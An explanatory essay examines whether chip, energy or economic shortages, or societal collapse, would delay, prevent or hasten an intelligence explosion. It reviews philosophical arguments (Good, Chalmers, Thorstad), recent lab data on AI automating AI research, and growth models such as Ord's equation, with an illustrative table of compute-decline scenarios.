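# Would Resource Shortages or Societal Collapse Accelerate or Delay an Intelligence Explosion?

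## What an intelligence explosion is, and what shortage or collapse might do to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far beyond the human level. It would begin once AI systems could build better AI systems. The idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. The phrase "technological singularity" often refers to the same event, though some writers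 use it for any radical change that new technology brings.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economists have since questioned it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out two ways for it to fail even if machines can do all the research. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may run short of something that cleverness alone cannot supply. They therefore set a stricter test, which they call self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress speeds up through the work of AI systems alone, with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. (They keep "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme, in which capabilities reach infinity at a finite date.)

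Part of Good's loop now exists. Building an AI model takes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing the training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how AI has taken on more of this work. Until 2023, people wrote everything. Then came chatbots that supplied snippets of code, followed by agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps on their own. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. If their work yields a better model, that model powers the next round of agents. In the full form of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its successor unaided. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

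The agents are better at speeding up code than at choosing what to work on. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the British government's AI Security Institute reports that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

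### Where AI-driven AI research stands

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of work at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, and that none of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the count. The share of work Claude leads may also differ from its share of progress, since the tasks it leads may be the ones that matter least.

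OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that some of that rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. The same article says that the researchers responsible for the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some of them described working ideas out in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent.

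In an interview summarised in unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed part of the lab's recent progress to recursive self-improvement but did not quantify it.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has carried out an outside check on one company, Anthropic. It examined internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and did not think that faster growth in computing power explained it. The study has serious limits, which Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo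 de sus modelos* sets out: Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Even a doubled pace could fall short of self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score. They roughly calculate that the loop would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude had multiplied their output by four. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the 15 per cent threshold.

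The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys, and Cunningham and colleagues think an overestimate is very likely. That would put the true return further below the threshold. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising, so they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The technical literature gives a similar picture. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) found systems that keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing the next ones, but no demonstration of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

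All of this evidence comes from years when resources were plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Nobody has yet observed the loop with fixed inputs, let alone shrinking ones.

### What the loop consumes

- Compute, the usual word for computing power, trains new models, tests ideas for improving them and runs the agents that do part of the research.
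- Electricity powers and cools the data centres that hold the computers.
- Chips perform the calculations, and their manufacture takes specialised factories as well as very pure silicon, gases and metals.
- Skilled people choose the problems, judge the results, and build and repair the factories and data centres.
- Money pays for everything else, mostly before the resulting model has earned anything.
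- Data, from ordinary text to purpose-built exercises, gives the models something to learn from.

Only about 10 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and experiments took most of the rest. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. As agents do more of the research, a chip shortage would increasingly limit research labour as well as experiments and training runs.

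How much damage a shortage does depends on whether something else can replace the missing input. Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if more of one is of little use without the other. An input with no good substitute becomes a bottleneck. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. That suggests agents can partly substitute for compute and staff, though nobody had to make the trade. At Anthropic, agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, so more agents would not help much there without more human attention. The most important pair here is research labour and compute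 for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the main attempt to measure substitution between them was inconclusive.

AI laboratories rely largely on outside investment, so their budgets depend more on what investors expect of AI than on what it currently earns. A financial panic could cut off research funding even if every chip and power station still worked.

### Shortage, shock and collapse

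In a shortage, an input becomes scarcer or more expensive while institutions keep working. For example, chip factories cannot fill their orders, or new data centres wait years for a grid connection. Existing machines keep running, so the main effect is slower growth. Companies can still borrow, hire and trade, and they have a reason to look for ways to use less of the scarce input.

A shock is a sudden loss of something already in use or in regular supply, as when an earthquake closes chip factories or the power grid fails. Its effect depends heavily on what is lost. If deliveries of new chips stop, the chips already installed keep working and wear out over years. A power failure idles all the chips at once, but they are intact when the power returns.

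Anthropic's essay includes both disturbances in a scenario where AI progress stalls. Chip fabrication or grid expansion might limit the pace of progress, or a sudden drop in the supply of compute or electricity might slow the work and make further investment more expensive. Anthropic thinks this scenario is unlikely because every capability it can measure has stayed on trend so far. That is fair evidence against a ceiling on what present methods can achieve, but much weaker evidence about an interruption of supply, because the trend comes from a period without a severe interruption.

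Societal collapse is a large and lasting loss of population, production, trade and institutions over a wide area. It removes several inputs at once, along with the usual means of overcoming a shortage. For example, a firm that cannot buy enough chips can pay engineers to make its software more efficient. After a collapse, there may be no firm, no one to train the engineers, and no surplus food to free them from farming. Most shocks do not become collapses, but one can if the damage spreads faster than people can repair it.

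### The start date and the speed

Whether an intelligence explosion would come sooner or later is a question about when it starts, which is separate from how fast it goes after that. A single disturbance can delay the start but speed up what follows, or do the reverse.

Before an intelligence explosion starts, much of AI progress comes from growing inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 a year. Together, these gains are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 13.5 each year. If a shortage froze training compute while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace would take about 2.4 years. This rough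 estimate probably understates the delay, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and some of those algorithms help only in larger training runs.

Once acceleration is self-sustaining, progress would by definition speed up even if inputs stayed constant. A freeze on inputs that would have delayed the start might then fail to stop the explosion, although losing existing compute still could. The relative importance of the inputs also changes. A lack of skilled people delays the start while people direct the research, but once AI systems direct it, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on the available compute and on how quickly the systems find new efficiencies.

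A disturbance can affect when an explosion starts and how fast it then proceeds in different ways, most clearly when hardware and software advance unevenly. If it held back research on algorithms while chips went on accumulating, the explosion would start late but could then proceed quickly by using the large stock of idle capacity, which researchers call a computing overhang. A chip shortage that drove researchers to find very efficient algorithms might instead lead to an early start on little hardware, followed by slow growth. AI progress may also cross the threshold only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the research until a part that it cannot speed up limits overall progress.

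### The possible answers

One view is that scarcity spurs invention. Economists use the term induced innovation for invention aimed at saving or replacing an input that has become expensive. To bring the start date forward, though, the savings must more than make up for the shortage. At the growth rates above, if a shortage halved the yearly growth of training compute from 4.5-fold to 2.25-fold, algorithms would have to improve 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold just to keep the old date. If compute stopped growing, they would have to improve 13.5-fold a year.

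Another view is that scarcity slows research, because testing ideas for better algorithms takes compute, and a laboratory with fewer chips learns less each month. This view is stronger the harder it turns out to be to make up for missing compute with more research labour.

A third possibility is that scarcity changes the direction of research but not, by much, the total amount. Researchers short of chips might turn from training larger models to making existing ones cheaper to run. The effect on the date of an intelligence explosion would then depend on what the new research produced. Cheaper agents could do more AI research, but a cheaper customer-service chatbot would contribute little to it.

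The disagreement about collapse is over how long it would interrupt progress toward an intelligence explosion. A collapse could delay the explosion, halt the work for a period that may or may not end, or prevent the explosion permanently. David Chalmers, the philosopher who gave Good's argument its best-known formal version, uses the term "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Whether a collapse would be a temporary or permanent defeater depends on whether the survivors or their descendants could rebuild an industry able to make advanced chips, and whether they would want to.

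## The argument from self-improvement and the objections from scarcity and disaster

Good made his case in a few sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt it with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

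1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Here, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Chalmers chose such wide spans to be cautious, but they limit the argument's use in predicting when an intelligence explosion would happen. A shortage could last twenty years without contradicting any of the four lines. The argument is more useful for working out which step a shortage or disaster would affect.

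Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and within centuries people should be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. For premise 2, he argues that people will probably be able to improve the method that first produces AI. For example, a learning algorithm that reaches human level is unlikely to be the best possible one.

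Premise 3 is a stricter form of Good's reasoning. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its designer, AI₀, by some amount δ. Chalmers argues that AI₁ can design a system AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, that AI₂ can do the same again, and that enough of these steps lead to AI++. This depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He concedes that this thesis is probably the best place to attack the argument. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation led to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

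All three premises depend on physical resources, which Chalmers mostly takes for granted. In 2010 he thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and a chip shortage would hardly matter if that were still true. But much of the progress since then has come from training on more and more compute, so a shortage now matters more to his premises than it did when he wrote them.

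### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers describes three kinds of defeaters, which keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others: disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A disaster such as a nuclear war might set back technology enormously. People or their successors might also decide that an intelligence explosion would be bad and prevent the research that could lead to it. Chalmers does not estimate how likely these defeaters are. He thinks nothing internal to AI can rule them out, so the probability of a disaster has to be estimated from other evidence.

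The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and was unimpressed. Writing for IEET, a technology think tank, he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. That would make the conclusion nearly empty, since anything happens if nothing prevents it. Chalmers's published definition is narrower and covers only cases where a capacity exists but goes unused. If greater intelligence stopped bringing greater design ability, premise 3 would be false, and the explosion would fail without any defeater.

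In a footnote, Chalmers admits that the line is blurry between circumstances that stop someone from using a capacity and circumstances that mean the capacity was never there. He says resource limits might fall on either side, but that this will not matter much for his purposes. The distinction matters a great deal for the effect of scarcity, as two examples show.

Suppose a blockade stops chip exports for ten years. Engineers still know how to build better AI and would do so if the chips arrived. The blockade is a defeater, so the argument's premises remain true and its conclusion comes true later.

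Suppose that each generation of AI takes ten times as much energy to develop as the one before, and that no power system on Earth could supply enough for the fifth. The fourth generation would then lack the capacity to build a better successor, even in the best achievable circumstances. Waiting would not help, and premise 3 would be false.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later answer to his critics, Chalmers lists "catastrophes and resource limitations" together as situational defeaters. Scarcity therefore doesn't count against his premises, though he does not argue for classifying it this way. But if every resource limit is a defeater, the argument shows only that superintelligence will come if there are enough resources to build it, however much that takes. It seems more sensible to treat a limit as a defeater if supply could recover or people could find a substitute, and as a missing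 capacity if the process would outgrow any supply it could realistically have.

Chalmers also briefly addresses self-destruction in the same reply. Prinz (2013), a philosopher responding to the original article, describes AI++ as likely but not quite inevitable on Chalmers's argument. He also suggests, as Chalmers reports, that people may destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons before they get there. Chalmers answers "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and says he is happy with the limited conclusion. His argument is therefore compatible with a collapse that delays the explosion by a century or prevents it forever.

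Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon come closer to the question of timing in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), which lists "speed bumps" that might slow progress toward AI and "accelerators" that might hasten it. The speed bumps include societal collapse, an end to the steady improvement of chips, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, and disinclination. They write that scientific progress "would not continue" during a collapse, which leaves open whether it would later resume.

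The accelerators they list include more hardware, better algorithms, larger data sets and economic incentives, but not scarcity. Because the list is short, the omission is only weak evidence that scarcity wouldn't speed up progress, and induced innovation could fit under incentives.

### Bottlenecks and the replies to them

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater. Two of his five reasons concern scarcity.

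One objection is that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. Suppose that improving an AI system takes ten months, and that better AI eliminates nine of them. The work still takes one month, so it goes at most ten times faster, however clever the AI becomes. Thorstad makes this point about the components of an algorithm and then applies it to hardware. Better hardware requires people or machines to mine materials, build factories and equipment, and generate and distribute large amounts of energy. He finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and one slow process might be enough to delay the rest.

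Thorstad's other reason is that rapid growth runs into physical constraints. His example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. As engineers pack transistors more tightly, the circuits need more energy and can overheat. New semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that scale quantum effects begin to interfere. He thinks that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar limits, and that growth will slow at least while people look for a way around them.

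Thorstad also thinks that Chalmers has too little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers says that Alan Turing's advantage over an average person in design ability was relatively small, yet his designs led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas, depleted resources or met bottlenecks. Success under those conditions cannot show that returns will hold up over many generations of machines.

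Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion need much better evidence than they have given, but he does not claim to have shown that one is physically impossible. The limits he describes would also apply in a prosperous world, and a shortage would only make some of them take effect earlier. They affect how far and how fast an explosion could go more than when it would start. If research became ten times faster and then hit a bottleneck, the result would fall short of what he calls a singularity but would still be an extraordinary change.

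The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel had answered similar objections more than a decade earlier in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They respond to a list of possible limiting factors by the futurist Anders Sandberg, including economic growth, investment, slow experiments and scarce hardware. They assume that someone has already built a machine of human-level intelligence that understands its own design. They define an explosion as a rise from there to roughly 100 or 1,000 times the human level, and they would accept even a century-long climb as an explosion of sorts.

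They argue that such a machine would attract investment whatever the state of the economy. Japan's economy was stagnant when they wrote, but they had no doubt that its government and companies would pay to develop a powerful AI if someone demonstrated one. Competition between countries would add to the funding, as it did for the Apollo programme. This argument is reasonable for a recession that comes after the breakthrough, but it does not cover a collapse, because they explicitly assume that technologically advanced nations with working research sectors still exist.

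Before the breakthrough, the danger they consider is a permanent lack of investment. They think this is unlikely, partly because progress in neighbouring fields keeps reducing the effort needed to build advanced AI. A long shortage would weaken that reason, since those fields also need equipment and researchers.

Their answer on experiments is more ingenious. Laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of available talent and experimental speed at the same time. They conclude that more scientists, human or artificial, would find faster ways to experiment.

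That argument gives good reason to think the first additional AI researchers would help, but much weaker reason to think the millionth would. Once researchers are plentiful, something else would limit progress, probably the compute that experiments need. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that they have no solid basis for saying where the limits on experiments lie. Estimates disagree on whether compute already holds research back.

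They think hardware would most affect the beginning of an explosion. If the first human-level machine needed a supercomputer, the world might build hundreds more with a massive effort, but not a million within a couple of years. Much of such a machine's power comes from the ability to copy it, so the explosion would start slowly, then speed up as hardware became cheaper and the machines helped design more of it. If ordinary computers were enough, the explosion would start at full speed.

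A shortage matters mainly if the machines need supercomputers. In that case, Loosemore and Goertzel expect a slow start to give way to rapid growth because hardware costs fall. But in a shortage, those costs rise or fall more slowly, so the slow start could last as long as the shortage. If the machines could run on modest hardware, however, even a severe chip shortage might leave enough computers in the world for an explosion to begin.

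The inventor Ray Kurzweil offers a more general reply to such limits. He claims that whenever a technology approaches a barrier, people invent a new technology that gets past it. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. His main evidence is the history of computing, in which electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, while computing power kept growing. He adds that wars and depressions did not interrupt the trend, though historians would need to check that claim.

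*Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity* uses a simple calculation to argue against the idea that change can keep accelerating. Life began roughly five billion years ago, human evolution five million years ago and technological civilisation five thousand years ago. If each phase continued to last a thousandth as long as the one before, the next two would take five years and then two days. Nobody could develop new energy sources and test new technologies in that time.

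The history of computing does show that a barrier for one technology need not be a barrier for the next. It shows less about what happens when resources run short, because the industry kept Moore's law going by putting vastly more labour and capital into research. Thorstad cites an economic review by Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. If the next barrier takes a still larger effort, a world with less labour and capital to spare may not get past it, or may take much longer.

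### Ecological limits and the promise of relief

In *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Kent Peacock (2017) considers limits that affect every industry, whereas a chip shortage affects only one. He argues that Kurzweil and others who expect an intelligence explosion greatly underestimate the risks of climate change and biodiversity loss, and how far technology depends on a healthy biosphere. He describes the present situation as an ecological bottleneck and warns against relying on hypothetical advances in AI to get out of it. He would continue to develop information technology, but he puts his trust in human ingenuity because it has a record of producing the innovations people needed to survive earlier challenges.

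Several of the studies Peacock cites deal with energy return on investment, the energy a source yields for each unit of energy spent obtaining it. If this return fell, a general energy shortage could affect AI research even if nobody cut off its electricity. A source that returns twenty units for each unit spent uses 5 per cent of its output to obtain energy, while one that returns only four uses 25 per cent. Less is then left for everything else, and data centres and chip factories have to compete for it with farms, transport and homes.

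Whether ecological limits come first depends on when they take hold and when an intelligence explosion would occur, and the second date has become harder to estimate since 2017. Climate change and resource depletion mostly do their damage over decades, so they would have plenty of time to interfere with an explosion a century or more away, which Chalmers's time frame allows. But AI systems now do a substantial part of AI research, so an explosion within a few years is at least a realistic possibility, and slow ecological decline might do little to stop it. Peacock's case is therefore stronger the later one expects the explosion to come. It is also stronger if ecological damage can cause sudden failures, such as simultaneous harvest losses, rather than a gradual rise in costs.

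Optimists answer that AI would relieve scarcity. A capable enough system might recycle materials that now go to waste, find and extract ores too expensive to mine today, or develop new sources of energy. *The industrial explosion* describes how far this could go. Once machines can do all physical work, robots directed by AI could carry out every economic task, including building more robots. Those robots would increase production further, and this growth would continue until it reached physical limits.

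This answer is circular if the shortage delays the start of an intelligence explosion, because the shortage prevents people from building the advanced AI that is supposed to end it. The same problem applies to the robots in *The industrial explosion*, which can multiply only after they have taken over all physical labour. Until then, people have to supply the missing material or energy by other means, or do without it.

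Less advanced AI can break the circle if it can provide some relief. Existing systems might help engineers design more efficient chips, run a power grid with less waste or search for ore deposits. But the relief has to exceed the additional demand that AI creates. If AI tools freed 10 per cent of the power that data centres use, and the next generation of models needed twice as much power, most of the shortage would remain. New mines and power stations also take years to build, even after someone has found a better way to build them.

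The argument that advanced AI could relieve shortages is much stronger once an intelligence explosion has begun, because the advanced systems would exist by then and could work on the shortages that slowed them.

### Whether a slower economy slows AI

Slow economic growth is a milder form of scarcity. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for humanity), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) assumed that slow growth would delay advanced AI. He mainly asked whether it would give safety researchers more time. That question depends on the premise that growth "speeds up time" for AI research, and he imagined worlds in which dangerous AI arrives in 2055 instead of 2035.

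Wei Dai illustrated the premise with numbers in a comment on the post. If building advanced AI takes 1,000 units of work and researchers now do 10 units a year, they would need 100 years in a stagnant economy. They would need only about 35 if their effort grew by 5 per cent a year along with the economy.

By the same calculation, the work would take about 70 years at 1 per cent growth a year and about 41 at 4 per cent, the two rates that Yudkowsky compares, a difference of nearly three decades. If the economy shrank and the yearly effort fell by more than 1 per cent a year indefinitely, the total would never reach 1,000 units, so the decline would prevent an intelligence explosion rather than delay it.

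These figures are all based on the assumption that AI research grows and shrinks with the economy, which several people disputed in their replies to Yudkowsky. Kawoomba, another commenter, pointed out that research and development is such a small part of world output that almost anything else could outweigh the effect of growth. For example, a cold war between the United States and China would slow both economies but speed up research on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that the share is small. Kawoomba also suggested that a stagnant economy might put more resources into using advanced technology to remove its remaining inefficiencies, but found it hard to weigh this against the research that a worldwide boom would fund.

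Others in the same discussion doubted that money limited progress in computing. One thought that semiconductor research already had about as much money as it could use, so having somewhat less might do little harm. Another noted that computing had kept advancing while much of the economy stagnated. A third expected that only an extremely large downturn could slow AI by then.

The critics are right that AI research does not move in step with the whole economy, since training compute has grown far faster than world output in recent years. But the argument that AI research could survive a downturn because it takes up a small share of the economy has probably become weaker. A cheap research field can survive a recession almost unnoticed, but laboratories that rely on outside investors could lose a much larger share of their budgets than the economy loses of its output.

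Katja Grace, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*. She denies that growth is like speeding up time. Unless the population also grows, the number of AI researchers need not change much, but each gets more done. Robotic cars would give researchers back the hours they spend driving, and other better tools would save them smaller amounts of time. Grace sees this as a reason to think growth could help safety research, because one person can carry a line of thought further before someone less experienced takes over.

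Her argument does not undermine the premise about timing, and even supplies a mechanism for it. If growth frees researchers' time, then scarcity reduces the research they can do in a year, even if nobody cuts the laboratory's budget, because they have to queue for food or wait for the power to come back.

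## Models of AI research when computing power is short or shrinking

Wei Dai's calculation added up units of research until they reached a fixed total, which makes sense while people do the research. Once AI systems do it, each improvement increases the amount of research they can do, so the speed of progress depends on the progress already made. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation economists usually use for this and argues that it makes an explosion look easier than it is.

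### The basic equation

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, starts from a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research work they do with a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The other symbols are:

- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is research productivity, or how much progress a given amount of labour yields.
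- λ (at most 1) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, it takes four times as many.
- β (above 0) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

Now suppose that AI systems can do all the research as well as people can. Research labour is then the compute that goes into research, C, multiplied by the work each unit of compute does, A. Putting CA in place of L gives

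dA/dt = δ C^λ A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The exponent r determines how A grows. If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so A grows by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, the percentage falls over time unless someone adds compute. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens when λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

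Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something would intervene first, so the blow-up date is best read as a rough marker for when A has become enormous. He adds that an explosion in efficiency is really an explosion of research labour. AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### Delay and prevention

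If compute stays constant, the time until the blow-up is

1 / [(r − 1) δ C^λ A₀^(r−1)]

where A₀ is the starting efficiency. Compute enters only through C^λ, so the wait is proportional to 1/C^λ. Ord does not apply the equation to shortages. The figures below are illustrative arithmetic, not his, and the starting values are invented: λ is 0.5, and the blow-up is five years away if compute stays at its present level.

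| What happens to compute | Years until the blow-up |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | 5.0 |
| Halves at once, then stays constant | 7.1 |
| Falls by 90 per cent at once, then stays constant | 15.8 |
| Declines at 20 per cent a year | 6.9 |
| Declines at 30 per cent a year | 9.2 |
| Declines at 39 per cent a year | 18.9 |
| Declines at 40 per cent a year or faster | Never |

(The yearly declines are continuous rates. A continuous decline of 40 per cent removes about a third of the stock each year.)

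A single loss of nine-tenths of all compute delays the explosion by about eleven years, while a steady decline of 40 per cent a year prevents it. The explosion requires a fixed total of research, here five years' worth at the present pace. After a single loss, research accumulates slowly but without limit, so it eventually reaches that total. Under a steady decline, each year adds less research than the one before. With λ at 0.5, a 40 per cent decline in compute slows research by 20 per cent a year, so the total approaches 1/0.2, or five years' worth, but never reaches it.

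A shortage of computing power delays an intelligence explosion, and a fast enough decline prevents it. The closer the explosion was, the faster the decline must be to prevent it. If the explosion was twenty years off, a decline of 10 per cent a year would be enough. If it was two years off, the decline would have to reach a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, which leaves little more than a third of the chips after one year. A collapse that closed the chip factories would start such a decline as the installed machines wore out. Its effect would depend on how quickly the machines failed and whether anyone rebuilt the factories in time.

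The timing of a single loss also matters. If compute halves four years into the five-year period, only the last year of work takes longer, and the delay is about five months. A complete power cut that lasts two years causes a delay of exactly two years, because the equation has no term for lost knowledge. Leaving that out is optimistic for a collapse, in which people might lose software, records and skills along with the machines.

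### Whether scarcity could bring the date forward

In this model, less compute cannot bring the explosion forward. Research accumulates at a rate of δC^λ, so removing compute at any time lowers the total from then on. Scarcity could accelerate the explosion only by changing something else in the equation, most obviously research productivity, δ.

If compute halves and λ is 0.5, δ has to rise by a factor of √2, or 41 per cent, to keep the original date, and by more to advance it. If λ is 1, δ has to double to keep the date. If compute instead declines at 20 per cent a year and λ is 0.5, δ has to grow at 10 per cent a year for as long as the decline lasts.

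The 41 per cent rise has to be an improvement in research and has to come on top of the improvement that would have happened anyway, though it does not sound outlandish in a field where algorithms improve several-fold a year. Suppose a laboratory short of chips makes a one-off discovery that halves the compute needed to run its models. That raises A but does not change δ. With r at 1.1, offsetting a halving of compute this way would take a 32-fold gain in A. Even with r close to 1.5, the highest value possible when λ is 0.5, it would take a doubling. A one-off gain looks much the same at first as a lasting increase in the rate of discovery, so measured efficiency gains at laboratories short of chips need careful interpretation.

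Cunningham and colleagues suggest in an appendix why scarcity might make research more productive. Most algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones. This may be inherent to algorithms, or it may be because researchers expected ever more compute and looked for methods that would use it. Under a lasting limit, they might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the equation with a constant δ underestimates progress during a long shortage. But Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the size of this gain, and their argument is more about the direction of research than the amount.

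### Whether r is above 1

The dates in the table exist only if r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They define r as λ divided by β, while Ord's r uses the difference between them, but both pass 1 at the same point. They calculate that if returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They also say the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

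Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a much more borderline result. His model holds compute and the human research staff fixed. AI can then speed up research by doing more work per unit of compute or by taking over more kinds of task, and an explosion needs fast enough progress on both. His central estimate of the return on efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and his estimate of the return on capability is 3.45. He ran simulations that drew each uncertain input from its plausible range, and 49 per cent ended in an explosion. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress did, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49 per cent figure largely reflects ignorance about whether an explosion would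 happen.

Compute does not appear in the formula for r, so on this view a shortage changes how fast the loop runs but not whether it reinforces itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same result with a number modelled on reproduction, which compares the boost that an improvement gives to later research with the extra difficulty of that research. Above 1, small gains grow with each development cycle, and below 1 they fade. More compute speeds up both sides equally, so the number does not change. Burtsev does allow an exception, because compute can raise the share of AI-produced ideas that survive testing and make it into the next model. A laboratory that could no longer test most of its agents' ideas might therefore fall below the threshold that it had passed when chips were plentiful.

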